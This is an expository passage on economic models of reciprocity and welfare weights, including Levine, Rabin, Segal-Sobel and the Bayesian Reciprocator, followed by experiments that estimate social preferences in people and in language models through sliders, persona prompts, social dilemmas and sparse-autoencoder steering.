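Rejecting 8–2 always costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8, so a responder who puts a fixed weight r on the proposer's payoff rejects it if r is below −1/4, whatever else the proposer could have done. Inequity aversion depends only on the payoffs, so it also predicts the same rejection rate in every row. But payoffs matter too, since 18% rejected the offer when the proposer had no choice and so could not have intended anything by it.

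The same three economists ran another ultimatum game in which rejecting an 8–2 split took 2 points from each player. Rejection left the gap between the players at 6 points, so a responder who only disliked inequality had no reason to reject. Still, 19% did, compared with 56% when rejection left both players with nothing. More than 19% may have wanted to retaliate, but giving up 2 points now took only 2 from the proposer instead of 8.

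Evidence that people reward good intentions is weaker. In an experiment by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, one player could give up 100 units so that the other would get 400. Second players rewarded this sacrifice no more when the first player chose it than when the first player had no alternative. McCabe, Rigdon and Smith found the opposite in a different game, where two-thirds of second players returned a kindness when it was voluntary and only a third did when it was forced.

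The simplest fix is Charness and Rabin's third parameter, θ, which they subtract from both of their weights when the other player has misbehaved. The social-welfare agent in the earlier table of splits had σ = 0.2 and accepted an offer of 2 out of 10. With θ = 0.6, its weight on the other player's payoff falls to −0.4, so accepting is worth 1.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.4 and it rejects the offer. But the modeller still has to define which actions by the other player count as misbehaviour.

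### A weight that depends on the other's type

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, avoids defining misbehaviour by having people respond to what sort of person they think the other is. Agent i's welfare weight on agent j is

r = (aᵢ + λ × aⱼ)/(1 + λ)

Here aᵢ is agent i's altruism, between −1 and 1, and aⱼ is i's belief about agent j's altruism. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much aⱼ affects the weight, which is fixed when λ = 0.

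Levine estimated the model from the last of ten rounds of an ultimatum game over $10, played in four countries. He grouped the 130 demands into $5 (28% of demands, 100% accepted), $6 (52%, 82% accepted) and $7 (20%, 65% accepted). He then assumed three types of people, altruistic, normal and spiteful, each making one of the three demands, and settled on λ = 0.45, with a = 0.29 for altruists, −0.22 for normal people and −0.9 for spiteful ones.

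Before hearing a demand, a responder expects the proposer to be average, with an a of −0.21, which gives a normal responder an r of −0.22. A demand for $7 shows that the proposer is spiteful, with an a of −0.9, and r falls to (−0.22 − 0.45 × 0.9)/1.45 = −0.43.

| Demand | Responder accepts if r is above | Altruist's r | Normal responder's r | Spiteful responder's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −1 | 0.29 | −0.06 | −0.53 |
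| $6 | −0.67 | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| $7 | −0.43 | −0.08 | −0.43 | −0.90 |

Spiteful responders reject both $6 and $7. Normal ones are indifferent about $7, so some accept and some don't, as the data require.

With these three types, no fixed weight fits the data as well. If the weight is fixed (λ = 0), a normal responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a demand for $7 only if r is −3/7. But a proposer with that weight would get a utility of 3.71 from demanding $7 and 3.43 from demanding $6, so normal people would demand more than they do. Explaining the rejections takes more spite than is consistent with the modest demands, unless greedy demands provoke some of that spite.

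Levine tested the model on a centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player can take 80% of a pot and leave 20% for the other player, or pass, which doubles the pot. If both players pass every time, the game ends after the fourth turn and the first player gets the larger share. Selfish players who expect each other to be selfish would take the pot on the first turn, but hardly anyone did. On the last turn, 18% of second players passed, giving up $1.60 so that the first player would get $5.60 more. Levine used this turn to set the altruists' a at 1.60/5.60, or 0.29, and used the earlier turns to test the model.

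About 51% of second players passed on their first turn. In the model, all the altruists pass there, none of the spiteful players do, and some normal players do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a player who passed is an altruist is 0.28/0.51 = 0.55, up from 0.28. The average a of those who passed is therefore 0.06, and a normal first player's r towards them rises from −0.22 to −0.13. A normal first player still prefers to take on the next turn, because taking is worth 1.55 and passing 1.40, and three-quarters of first players did take. Measured by the model's utilities, players lost an average of 1.5 cents a game by departing from its predictions, compared with 14.5 cents for a model with selfish players.

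Levine's numbers fit other experiments less well. They imply that 72% of people are at least mildly spiteful towards a stranger. At the prices in Watson and colleagues' experiment, they predict that 20% of people would harm their partner, 80% would do nothing and nobody would help. In fact, about two-thirds helped and fewer than a tenth harmed. For Falk and colleagues' forced 8–2 offer, Levine's numbers predict that only the most spiteful 20% would reject, close to the actual 18%. But if choosing 8–2 over 5–5 marked a proposer as spiteful, normal responders would reject too, raising the predicted rejection rate to 72%. The actual rate was only 44%.

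### Kindness that depends on beliefs

In Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), players respond to how the other player is treating them, not to the other's character. How a player is treating someone depends on what that player believes. Suppose a couple would rather spend the evening together, but he prefers the opera and she prefers boxing. If she goes to the boxing expecting him to be there, she is going to meet him, but if she expects him to be at the opera, she is spoiling the evening for both of them. Her action is the same either way, so a table of payoffs can't show the difference. Rabin therefore used psychological games, which Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti developed in 1989 and in which utility depends on beliefs as well as actions.

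He measures a player's kindness as

kindness = (what the other gets − the equitable payoff)/(the most the other could get − the least)

The player takes the other's expected action as given and looks at the outcomes still available. The equitable payoff is halfway between the other's highest and lowest payoffs among those that are Pareto optimal. Kindness runs from −1 to 1/2. A player's utility is

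own payoff + the other's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

where the other's kindness is what the player believes it to be. If it is positive, being kind in return adds to utility, and if it is negative, being unkind does. A fairness equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each player maximises this utility and everyone's beliefs are correct.

Dividing the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by five gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If you expect the other player to cooperate, you can give them 0.6 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The equitable payoff is 0.3, so the kindness of cooperating is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and that of defecting is −0.5. If you expect them to defect, you can give them 1 or 0.2, and the kindness values are again 0.5 and −0.5.

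| What both players expect | Your utility if you cooperate | Your utility if you defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.35 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 |
| Both defect | 0 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.75 | 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05 |

The game has a friendly equilibrium, in which both players cooperate, and a hostile one, in which both defect. No fixed r can produce both in this game, because anyone who cares enough to cooperate with a cooperator (r above 2/3) would also cooperate with a defector, which requires only r above 1/4. Rabin's formula in effect gives a player r = 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 towards a cooperator and −0.5/0.8 = −0.63 towards a defector.

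At the original stakes, these weights shrink to 0.17 and −0.13, and only the hostile equilibrium remains. Rabin wanted fairness to matter less as stakes rise. He expects most people to turn down 10 cents out of $1 but to accept $1 million out of $10 million. However, he gives no unit for the payoffs, so the model can't predict the stakes at which cooperation will stop, and he calls its results qualitative.

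The model also explains why people aren't grateful for forced kindness. If the other player can only cooperate, the most and the least they could give you are the same, so Rabin sets their kindness at zero and you defect.

The couple also have a hostile equilibrium. Suppose each gets 1 from attending their own favourite event together, 0.5 from attending the other's favourite together, and nothing if they are apart. He is at the opera, she is at the boxing, and each knows that the other has refused to come. Her kindness to him is −1. If he joined her, he would gain 0.5 in payoff but lose the 1 he gets from revenge, so he stays at the opera. She stays at the boxing for the same reason.

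### Deriving the weight

Levine and Rabin both chose their formulas, whereas Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, asked what conditions someone's preferences must meet for a formula of this kind to describe them. They start from a player's ranking of their own strategies, given what the other player is doing, and make two main assumptions about it. First, the ranking obeys the usual rules for choices under risk, so mixing two strategies with the same third one doesn't change which is better. Second, between two strategies that leave the other player equally well off, the player prefers the one with the higher payoff for themselves.

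It follows that only the two players' payoffs matter, and that they enter in a straight line. The argument is the one the economist John Harsanyi used to show that a social planner who respects everyone's preferences must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Here the planner is a single player and the "society" is the two of them. The player maximises

own payoff + r(the other's strategy) × the other's payoff

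with a separate weight for each strategy the other might use. A further axiom, reciprocal altruism, holds that when the other switches to a nicer strategy and everything else stays equal, the player's ranking moves towards what the other would like. Segal and Sobel prove that, with some technical conditions, r is then higher for nicer strategies. They leave open what makes a strategy nice. It could be the highest payoff it lets the player reach, or the lowest it exposes them to.

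Their example is a dinner to which one guest brings the main course and the other brings the wine.

| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 15 for the cook, 30 for the wine guest | 9 and 10 |
| Pheasant | 20 and 20 | 10 and 20 |

A selfish cook always brings pheasant. Red wine pleases the cook, and if it raises r, the cook's weight on the wine guest's welfare, above 1/2, the cook brings beef as a favour. White wine annoys the cook, and if it lowers r below −1/10, the cook brings beef as a punishment. If the guest chooses the wine by tossing a coin, r may be about zero, and the cook brings pheasant. In standard game theory, a choice that is best against each of the other player's options is also best against any mixture of them, so changing the payoffs could not produce this behaviour. A model in which the weight depends on the other player's strategy can produce it without including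 beliefs about beliefs.

The derivation covers two players. With three players, the cook would also need a view about someone who is nice to the cook but mean to a friend. Segal and Sobel don't say what that view should be.

### How unkind is an 8–2 offer?

Two later models specify what counts as kind, and *Reciprocity Models Revisited* (Hinz and Nicklisch, 2015) tests them against each other. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger extended Rabin's approach to games in which players move in sequence. In their model, a proposer's kindness is what the responder gets minus the midpoint of what the proposer could have given. Falk and Fischbacher instead multiply the gap between the two players' payoffs by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the proposer could have made a better offer without ending up with less than the responder. If no better offer was available, it is ε, a number between 0 and 1 that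 measures how much the responder minds unequal outcomes that nobody chose. If every better offer would have left the proposer with less than the responder, the factor is between ε and 1, and it is lower the larger the proposer's shortfall would have been.

Applied to the four games at the start of the section, the two models give these values for the kindness of an 8–2 offer.

| Other option | Rejected 8–2 | Distance from midpoint | Gap × intention factor |
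|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% | 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 | −6 |
| 2–8 | 27% | 2 − 5 = −3 | −6ε |
| None | 18% | 0 | −6ε |
| 10–0 | 9% | 2 − 1 = 1 | −6ε |

The midpoint model wrongly predicts the most rejections when the alternative was 2–8. Responders seem to excuse a proposer for not giving away most of the money, and the midpoint model doesn't account for that. The intention factor does, and it correctly predicts the most rejections when the alternative was 5–5. But it predicts the same rejection rate for the other three games, although responders rejected less often when the proposer had passed up 10–0.

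Hinz and Nicklisch ran twelve small ultimatum games online with almost 500 people and also found faults in both models. Responders were not reliably more likely to reject offers further below the midpoint. The intention factor predicted behaviour well when proposers had two options but not when they had four. The factor compares the offer with one alternative at a time, so a single generous option makes every other offer look fully intentional. Hinz and Nicklisch suggest judging intention against the whole set of options, and how bad the offer is by the inequality it creates.

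### Intended effects and side effects

In these models, an unkind act counts as intentional if the agent could have done something kinder. Philosophers and lawyers usually require more than that, because people can foresee an effect without intending it. For example, a driver knows that taking the motorway will wear down the tyres but doesn't take it for that reason.

In 2018 Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal test of what an agent intended. Certain effects of an action were the agent's reason for acting if another available action would have been at least as good for the agent had those effects been going to happen anyway. The set of effects must be as small as possible, to exclude irrelevant ones. The agent intends a particular result only if it also thinks the result possible and likes it at least as much as the other results it might have brought about.

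In one example, a boulder blocks both Small's path and Large's way to a tree. Large loses 1 by pushing the boulder and gains 2 by reaching the tree, while Small gains 2 from a clear path.

| Effects that would happen anyway | Selfish Large: push, or stay | Large with r = 1: push, or stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, or 0 | 3, or 0 |
| Small's path is clear | 1, or 0 | 3, or 2 |
| Large can reach the tree | 1, or 2 | 3, or 2 |
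| Both | 1, or 2 | 3, or 4 |

The selfish Large would still push if Small's path were going to be clear anyway, but would not push if it could already reach the tree. It therefore intends to reach the tree, and helping Small is a side effect. The caring Large stops pushing only when both effects are guaranteed, so it intends both. The definition must test sets of effects because testing one effect at a time would imply that the caring Large intended nothing.

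Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors developed the idea further in 2024. Their definition applies to whole policies instead of single actions, and it allows an agent to intend an effect in some circumstances but not others. For example, Large might intend to clear Small's path only on days when the tree is out of reach. Based on this definition, they test reinforcement learning agents and language models for intent by guaranteeing the effect and seeing whether the agent changes what it does.

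By this standard, a selfish proposer doesn't intend to harm the responder, because the proposer would still take 8 over 5 if the responder were going to get 2 in any case. The responder's loss is a side effect of the proposer's gain. A proposer with any spite at all intends both the gain and the loss. Yet 44% of responders punished the choice of 8–2 over 5–5. Either they thought the proposers were spiteful, or they were punishing indifference to their loss. The second explanation seems more likely, since the proposer had an obvious selfish reason to choose 8–2. If it is right, a modeller who lets r fall only after intended harm will predict too little retaliation.

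### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, combine a variable weight with the kind of inference that the maze models used. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, maximises

own payoff + the sum, over the other agents, of (probability that the other is also a Reciprocator) × the other's payoff

The probability is the welfare weight r. It changes as the agent learns, in a loop with four steps.

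1. Start with a prior. The Reciprocator gives each new partner a 0.5 chance of being a Reciprocator and divides the rest equally among the other types it might meet.
2. Choose the action with the highest utility. With a small probability, any agent makes an error and does something else.
3. Watch what the other agent does, and work out how likely each type would have been to do it, given what that type would have believed at the time.
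4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and go on to the next game.

Suppose Alice can pay 1 to give Bob 3, or keep her money. Bob thinks Alice could be a Reciprocator, an altruist with r = 1, or a selfish agent. In this simplified version, an agent does what it intends 95% of the time. A Reciprocator gives if its r is above 1/3, so it gives at the prior of 0.5.

| What came before | What Alice does | Reciprocator (Bob's r) | Altruist | Selfish |
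|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gives | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Nothing | Keeps | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Bob kept | Gives | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Bob kept | Keeps | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

If Alice keeps her money at the start, Bob's r drops to 0.09. If she keeps it after he has kept his, r rises to 0.66, because a Reciprocator who had just seen Bob keep his money would have done the same. Bob can tell justified retaliation from selfishness only because he models what Alice believes about him. To avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, the Reciprocator assumes Alice believes about Bob what an outsider would believe after seeing exactly what both of them had seen.

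In the third row, Alice gives even to someone who has refused to give, which marks her as an altruist, so Bob's r towards her is as low as it would be towards a selfish agent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a parochial cooperator because it values only other Reciprocators. In Levine's model, by contrast, more altruistic people always get a higher weight. The Reciprocator's r is also never negative, so it withholds help but doesn't give up any of its own payoff to punish, and it would accept every offer in Falk and colleagues' games. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that changing the sign on the other agent's payoff could add punishment.

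### The tournaments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first had Reciprocators compete with altruists and selfish agents in populations of ten. A program generated a new game for every interaction, with two or three players and varying costs and benefits, so no agent could rely on a rule made for one game. Players then sometimes switched type, usually copying those who had earned more. The researchers measured each type's success by its long-run share of the population.

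When the same pair played only one or two games together, selfish agents did best. With three or more games, Reciprocators were the most common type. With nine games, they remained the most common as long as agents made errors in less than 30% of their actions. Reciprocators needed only a few games to recognise a selfish partner but took longer to tell an altruist from another Reciprocator, since both start by cooperating.

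In a second set of tournaments, no pair of agents met twice, but other agents could watch. Reciprocators took over once enough interactions were public. Watching also made altruists easier to spot, because they kept giving to agents known to be selfish.

The third set used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and populations of 100, so that Reciprocators could face classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its own move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Cooperation collapsed without Reciprocators when the error rate rose above about 10%, but with them it survived at two to three times that rate and when cooperation brought smaller gains. Reciprocators were the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation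 in evolutionary stochastic games*, also find that players who learn by Bayes' rule promote cooperation.

The reciprocators' prior covered exactly the types in the tournament, so another agent's true type was always among the possibilities they considered. They would lack this advantage outside a simulation, where people who meet a stranger have no complete list of possible types.

### Misread hostility

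The Reciprocator tolerates errors in action much better than errors in perception. When everyone could watch, cooperation survived even when more than 20% of moves were made in error, but selfish agents took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of moves.

The example of Bob and Alice, both Reciprocators, shows why. Bob gives, but Alice mistakenly thinks he kept. Her r falls to 0.09, so she keeps too. Bob thinks she saw his gift, so he can explain her response only as selfishness or a slip. His r falls to 0.09, and he keeps on his next turn. Alice thinks that he started the quarrel and that her refusal was an obvious response, after which a Reciprocator would have made up. Her r drops below 0.01. Both have acted reasonably, and the only move either misperceived was Bob's first.

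If Bob had kept by accident, Alice would have responded the same way at first. But Bob would have known what she had seen, taken her refusal as justified and given on his next turn. The spiral occurs only when the two agents have different records of what happened and each believes that the record is shared. They could stop it by comparing records, if they trusted each other's reports.

In Rabin's model, hostility can last even when neither player has misunderstood anything. Rabin proves that in every fairness equilibrium, either both players are kind or each is unkind or neutral. He also proves that every game has at least one equilibrium in which neither is kind, so choosing the payoffs cannot by itself guarantee that the players will be kind to each other.

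### Feigned kindness

An agent that rewards good motives gives others a reason to fake them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake being a Reciprocator, because the signal is the behaviour itself, and anyone who keeps it up is cooperating. They add that if a cheat only looked like a cooperator, others would find out after a few defections.

That may be too late. The selfish agents in the tournaments choose whatever gives them the highest payoff in the current game and don't plan ahead. A selfish agent that planned ahead could give up 1 so that Bob gains 3, which would raise Bob's r from 0.5 to 0.66. Bob would then be willing to give up 6 so that the agent gains 10, which he would have refused before. The agent could take the 10 and never give again. A Reciprocator will sacrifice more the more certain it is of its partner, so a selfish agent that plans ahead should build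 trust with small favours and betray it when the stakes are high.

Levine's model allows for planning. In his centipede game, even a spiteful first player passes on the first turn, hoping to gain more later. Since virtually every first player does this, the second player learns nothing from the pass and leaves r unchanged. A kind act is informative only when a selfish agent would expect to lose overall by faking it.

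### Several equilibria

When r depends on behaviour and behaviour depends on r, the same people can reach different equilibria. With the parameters Levine chose, everybody demanding $7 is also an equilibrium of the ultimatum game, and so is everybody demanding $8. If all types make the same demand, responders learn nothing about the proposer from it, and only spiteful ones reject it. Levine could rule out uniform demands of $5, $6, $9 and $10, but knowing everyone's altruism exactly would still not be enough to predict what they will demand.

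The Reciprocator's prior determines which equilibrium is reached. Suppose two Reciprocators can repeatedly give up 1 so that the other gains 3, and each assumes the other is either a Reciprocator or selfish. If the prior is 0.5, both give, and one gift raises r to 0.95. If it is 0.3, both keep, as selfish agents would, so neither learns anything about the other and they never start giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that their results held for a range of priors, probably because many of their generated games let an agent help without losing anything. A Reciprocator always helps in such cases, however low its r, while a selfish agent is indifferent and often doesn't.

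## Estimating the weights in people and language models

Many of the results so far, such as whether two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, depend on the size of the welfare weight r as well as its sign. To apply them to real agents, a modeller has to estimate r from choices in which helping the other agent lowers the chooser's own payoff. This takes four steps.

1. Choose allocations that separate the motives, so that an altruist, a selfish person and someone who dislikes inequality would choose differently.
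2. Fit a utility function with softmax choice, by finding the weights and the β that make the observed choices most likely.
3. Use the fitted function to predict choices that played no part in the fitting.
4. Use it to predict behaviour in another game.

Suppose a person can give up 1 point so that a stranger gets 4 more, and does so in 7 rounds out of 10. Under softmax choice, the chance of giving is 1/(1 + exp(−β × (4r − 1))), where r is the weight on the stranger's points and β is how reliably the person picks the option with higher utility. β × (4r − 1) must then be about 0.85, which many pairs of values fit, including r = 0.46 with β = 1 and r = 0.30 with β = 4. Testing the same person at a second exchange rate leaves only one pair. If they give up 1 point for a gain of only 2 in 4 rounds out of 10, then β × (2r − 1) is about −0.41, and the values that fit both rates are about r = 0.38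 and β = 1.66.

Two parameters can fit almost any two rates of giving, so a good fit alone is not evidence for the model. The model also predicts that at a gain of 3 the person will give in 5 or 6 rounds out of 10. If they give in 9, the utility function is missing something. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is a harder test. Someone with r = 0.38 should cooperate when they know the other player will defect, and defect when they know the other player will cooperate. A person who does the opposite is probably responding to how the other player behaved, which a model with a fixed r doesn't include.

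### Why dividing a fixed sum is not enough

Suppose the chooser in a standard dictator game has 10 units of money to split with another player. Each unit given, up to 5, raises the other player's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap between their payoffs by 2. Stanley and colleagues point out that such a game can't separate altruism from a dislike of inequality, because any gift up to half the money satisfies both motives.

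If the chooser is ahead in every option, inequity aversion with parameter β produces the same choices as a fixed weight of r = β/(1 − β), even when the total varies. To tell the two apart, some options must put the chooser behind. The table gives the utilities of three agents for two pairs of options. The altruist has r = 0.5, and the inequity-averse agent has α = 0.5 and β = 1/3, which also gives r = 0.5 when it is ahead.

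| Options | Selfish | Altruist | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) or (5, 5) | 6 or 5 | 7 or 7.5 | 4.67 or 5 |
| (5, 5) or (4, 9) | 5 or 4 | 7.5 or 8.5 | 5 or 1.5 |

The choice between (6, 2) and (5, 5) distinguishes the selfish agent from the other two, who both prefer the equal split. The choice between (5, 5) and (4, 9) distinguishes those two from each other, because only the altruist will accept a lower payoff to help someone who ends up with more.

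These pairs work for people who have only one of the motives. Linear utilities can't separate the motives of someone who has several, for the reason given earlier.

### The social value orientation slider

The slider described earlier turns six choices into an angle. Murphy and colleagues call people with angles above 57.15° altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° individualistic, and those below −12.04° competitive. Each boundary lies halfway between the scores that perfectly consistent people of the two neighbouring types would get.

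The six main items barely separate the two motives in the table, because someone who always minimises inequality scores 37.48°, which is within the range of 37.09° to 52.91° for someone who always maximises the total. Murphy and colleagues therefore added nine optional items. In one of them, the options range from 100 for the chooser and 50 for the other person to 70 for the chooser and 100 for the other. A person who wants equality chooses about 81 each, while a person who wants the largest total chooses 70 and 100. Of the 79 people who made consistently prosocial choices, 54% were closer to equality and 45% to the largest total.

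The slider gives stable scores over short periods. When 46 people took it twice, a week apart, their angles had a correlation of 0.915, and 41 of them stayed in the same category. The slider predicts cooperation only weakly. A separate group of 100 people took it and then played a prisoner's dilemma once, for money. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239, so angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in cooperation. This isn't surprising, since a player's choice also depends on what they expect the other player to do, which the slider doesn't measure.

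### 625 games and 526 utility functions

Stanley and colleagues covered a wider range of choices. They had 73 undergraduates repeatedly choose between two allocations, each giving the chooser and another participant between 1 and 5 points. With four payoffs and five values for each, there were 625 possible games. The participants also predicted each other's choices, which let the researchers estimate what people expected of others separately from what they wanted themselves.

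The researchers then compared 526 utility functions, built by switching 17 features on or off, such as separate terms for being ahead and being behind. They ranked the functions by a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The best had seven parameters: weights on the chooser's own payoff, on the other's payoff, on being behind and on being ahead, plus three exponents. Among the better-known forms, CES came 255th, Charness and Rabin's 268th and Fehr and Schmidt's 292nd. But a function that measures payoffs as gains and losses from a reference point of 3 fitted 37 of the 73 participants better than the top-ranked function did.

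| | Average weight in people's own choices | Average weight they expected in others |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| The other's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Stanley and colleagues report that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This is the average of individual ratios for only 30 participants, after the researchers excluded people with a negative weight on either payoff. A few people who barely care about the stranger can greatly raise such an average. For example, ratios of 2, 3 and 22 average 9. For the same 30 participants, the own payoff's share of the two weights combined averaged 0.755, which corresponds to a ratio of about three to one.

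The ratio also leaves out the dislike of being ahead, which makes people help those who have less. If the exponents are ignored, the average weights imply

r = (0.05 + 0.26)/(0.68 − 0.26) = about 0.7 when ahead

r = (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.68 + 0.02) = about 0.05 when behind

Charness and Rabin's estimates were almost the same, at 0.73 and roughly zero. The two experiments used different games and were more than twenty years apart, but both found that people care a good deal about a stranger who has less than they do and hardly at all about one who has more.

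It is less certain that people dislike being ahead more than being behind, which would reverse Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least β. In a linear function, the averages in the table would lead to the same choices as weights of 0.56 on one's own payoff, 0.17 on the other's, and 0.14 each on being behind and being ahead. Those weights imply more than three times as much altruism and an equal dislike of being behind and being ahead. The seven-parameter function can distinguish the two sets of weights only through its exponents. When Stanley and colleagues simulated players with known parameters, their estimates of two of the three exponents had correlations of only 0.39 and 0.37 with the true values.

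A third of participants had a negative weight on the other's payoff, which Stanley and colleagues interpret as spite or sadism. In Watson and colleagues' experiment, only 8.4% of people paid to harm a stranger. The two figures measure different things, because someone with a weight of −0.1 on the other's payoff and 0.3 on being ahead still helps a person who has less. Stanley and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their participants may have been punishing or competing, since they could meet again.

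### How observers update their beliefs

In Stanley and colleagues' Utility Bayesian Model, an observer assigns a probability to every combination of weights another person might have, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice.

Suppose an observer thinks a stranger's r is equally likely to be −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, then sees the stranger give up 1 point so that someone else gets 4 more. Under softmax choice with β = 1, the probabilities of this choice given each value of r are 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. The observer's probabilities for the four values become 0.02, 0.13, 0.37 and 0.48, and their average estimate of r rises from 0.25 to 0.65. A second observer who started out 85% sure that the stranger was selfish (r = 0), with 5% on each other value, would raise their average estimate only from 0.05 to 0.21. Neither observer would learn anything about r from a choice between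 two identical allocations.

To test the model, the researchers had 83 people watch four computer characters make choices and predict what each would choose next. One character maximised the total payoff, one its own payoff and one its lead, while the fourth minimised its own payoff. The model's prediction error was 5,811, compared with more than 10,000 for models that used only prior beliefs or only the latest choice. The researchers also tried more than 15,000 models in which observers sort others into a few types, such as good and evil, and the best of these had an error of about 8,470. People therefore seem to place others on a continuous scale. However, the test covered only two weights, and the characters always followed their goals.

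The participants in the other experiment wrongly expected each other to mind being behind and not to mind being ahead. The estimates from their actual choices were the reverse, as the table of average weights shows. The correlation between people's own altruism and the altruism they expected of others was only 0.03, so they weren't simply assuming that others were like themselves.

### Giving the slider to language models

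Researchers can ask a language model the same questions, but its answers may not measure anything stable. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the slider to eight models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each model answered once as a participant and once as an expert predicting what a participant would choose. Scores tended to be higher in the expert role, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested as a participant to prosocial as an expert. Listing the nine options in reverse order lowered scores on average but raised GPT-5.4's.

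The scores didn't predict whether the models would take the growing pot or pass in a centipede game. But the models took the pot less often when the researchers told them to act like a person who had given more prosocial answers to the slider. The exception was the last turn of a version in which passing there left both players with nothing. When the researchers used a realistic mixture of human answers, the models played more like people. The average error fell by 25% in the version that ended with nothing and by 36% in one that ended with an equal split. Even so, in the first of these versions, tossing a coin at every turn would have matched people's play more closely than six of the eight models did.

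These models can evidently predict how a person with a given concern for others would play. That ability is useful for simulating people, but it makes a model's own score harder to interpret, because the score may reflect whatever sort of participant the prompt suggested.

### From elicited preferences to play

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether language models' preferences, measured with standard instruments, predict their behaviour in games. They used 15 sets of allocation choices, ten established and five new, and three social dilemmas. The dilemmas were a public goods game, a collective-risk game in which both players may lose money if they contribute too little between them, and a common-pool game in which players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each game lasted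 one to five rounds, and the models knew the rule their scripted partner followed.

A low contribution in such a game may reflect selfishness or poor planning. Suppose each token contributed to a public good returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. In a single round, contributing a token costs the player 0.6 and gives the partner 0.8, so the player will contribute only if r is at least 0.75. But if the partner copies the player's previous contribution, a token contributed now also brings the player 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who looks ahead will then contribute in every round except the last, while one who considers only the current round will never contribute.

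The Preference-Behavior Model therefore estimates preferences and decision-making together. For preferences, it fits the weights on money, equality and the environment, and the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff. When the equality weight is zero, a share *a* corresponds to *r* = *a*/(1 − *a*). For decision-making, it fits how reliably the player picks the better option, how much the player discounts the future, and how often the player considers only the current round, repeats the last action or chooses at random.

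The three models tested were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Without instructions about what to value, all three weighted the other agent's money about as much as their own in the allocation choices (r of about 1), but r was close to zero in every game. In the public goods example, a player with r = 1 would contribute everything in the last round, and one with r = 0 would contribute nothing.

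Poor planning can't explain the whole difference. In the last round there was nothing left to plan, yet the models still earned more for themselves than their allocation choices implied. The models may have put less weight on the welfare of a partner that they knew was following a fixed rule. The experiment can't rule this out, because every partner was scripted.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas, written in ordinary language, with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment or only about a partner's money. The estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the allocation choices. The exact weights were less reliable. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.98 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

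Models fitted to one game also predicted choices in the others. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner with the persona's intended weights. The fitted models were usually at least as accurate, even though they used no information about the instructions. Models fitted to the collective-risk game made the best predictions for the other games, perhaps because it combines a personal cost, as in the public goods game, with the danger of a collective loss, as in the common-pool game.

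The transfer results are better evidence that instructions have consistent effects than that language models have stable preferences of their own. They average over 23 personas, and each persona's instructions were in the prompt in every game. Still, watching an instructed agent play one game seems to predict what it will do better than asking it to divide money.

### Looking inside the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal activity behind giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In a dictator game with 100 units, the model gave away 46.4% on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous, and 22.1% when one word was changed to describe it as selfish.

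The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. They selected the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. When they kept the prompt fixed but replaced the values of these features with those from the opposite prompt, the model's giving moved strongly towards the opposite behaviour.

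Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active in explicit-reasoning tasks than in quick-association tasks. Replacing these features under the generous prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 328 features picked at random from those that fitted neither kind of task.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a single direction that they could add to or subtract from the model's activity without giving the model a persona. In a trust game, adding it raised the average investment from 16.4% of the model's money to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the investment to 2.8%. The direction had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it wasn't simply making the model produce larger numbers.

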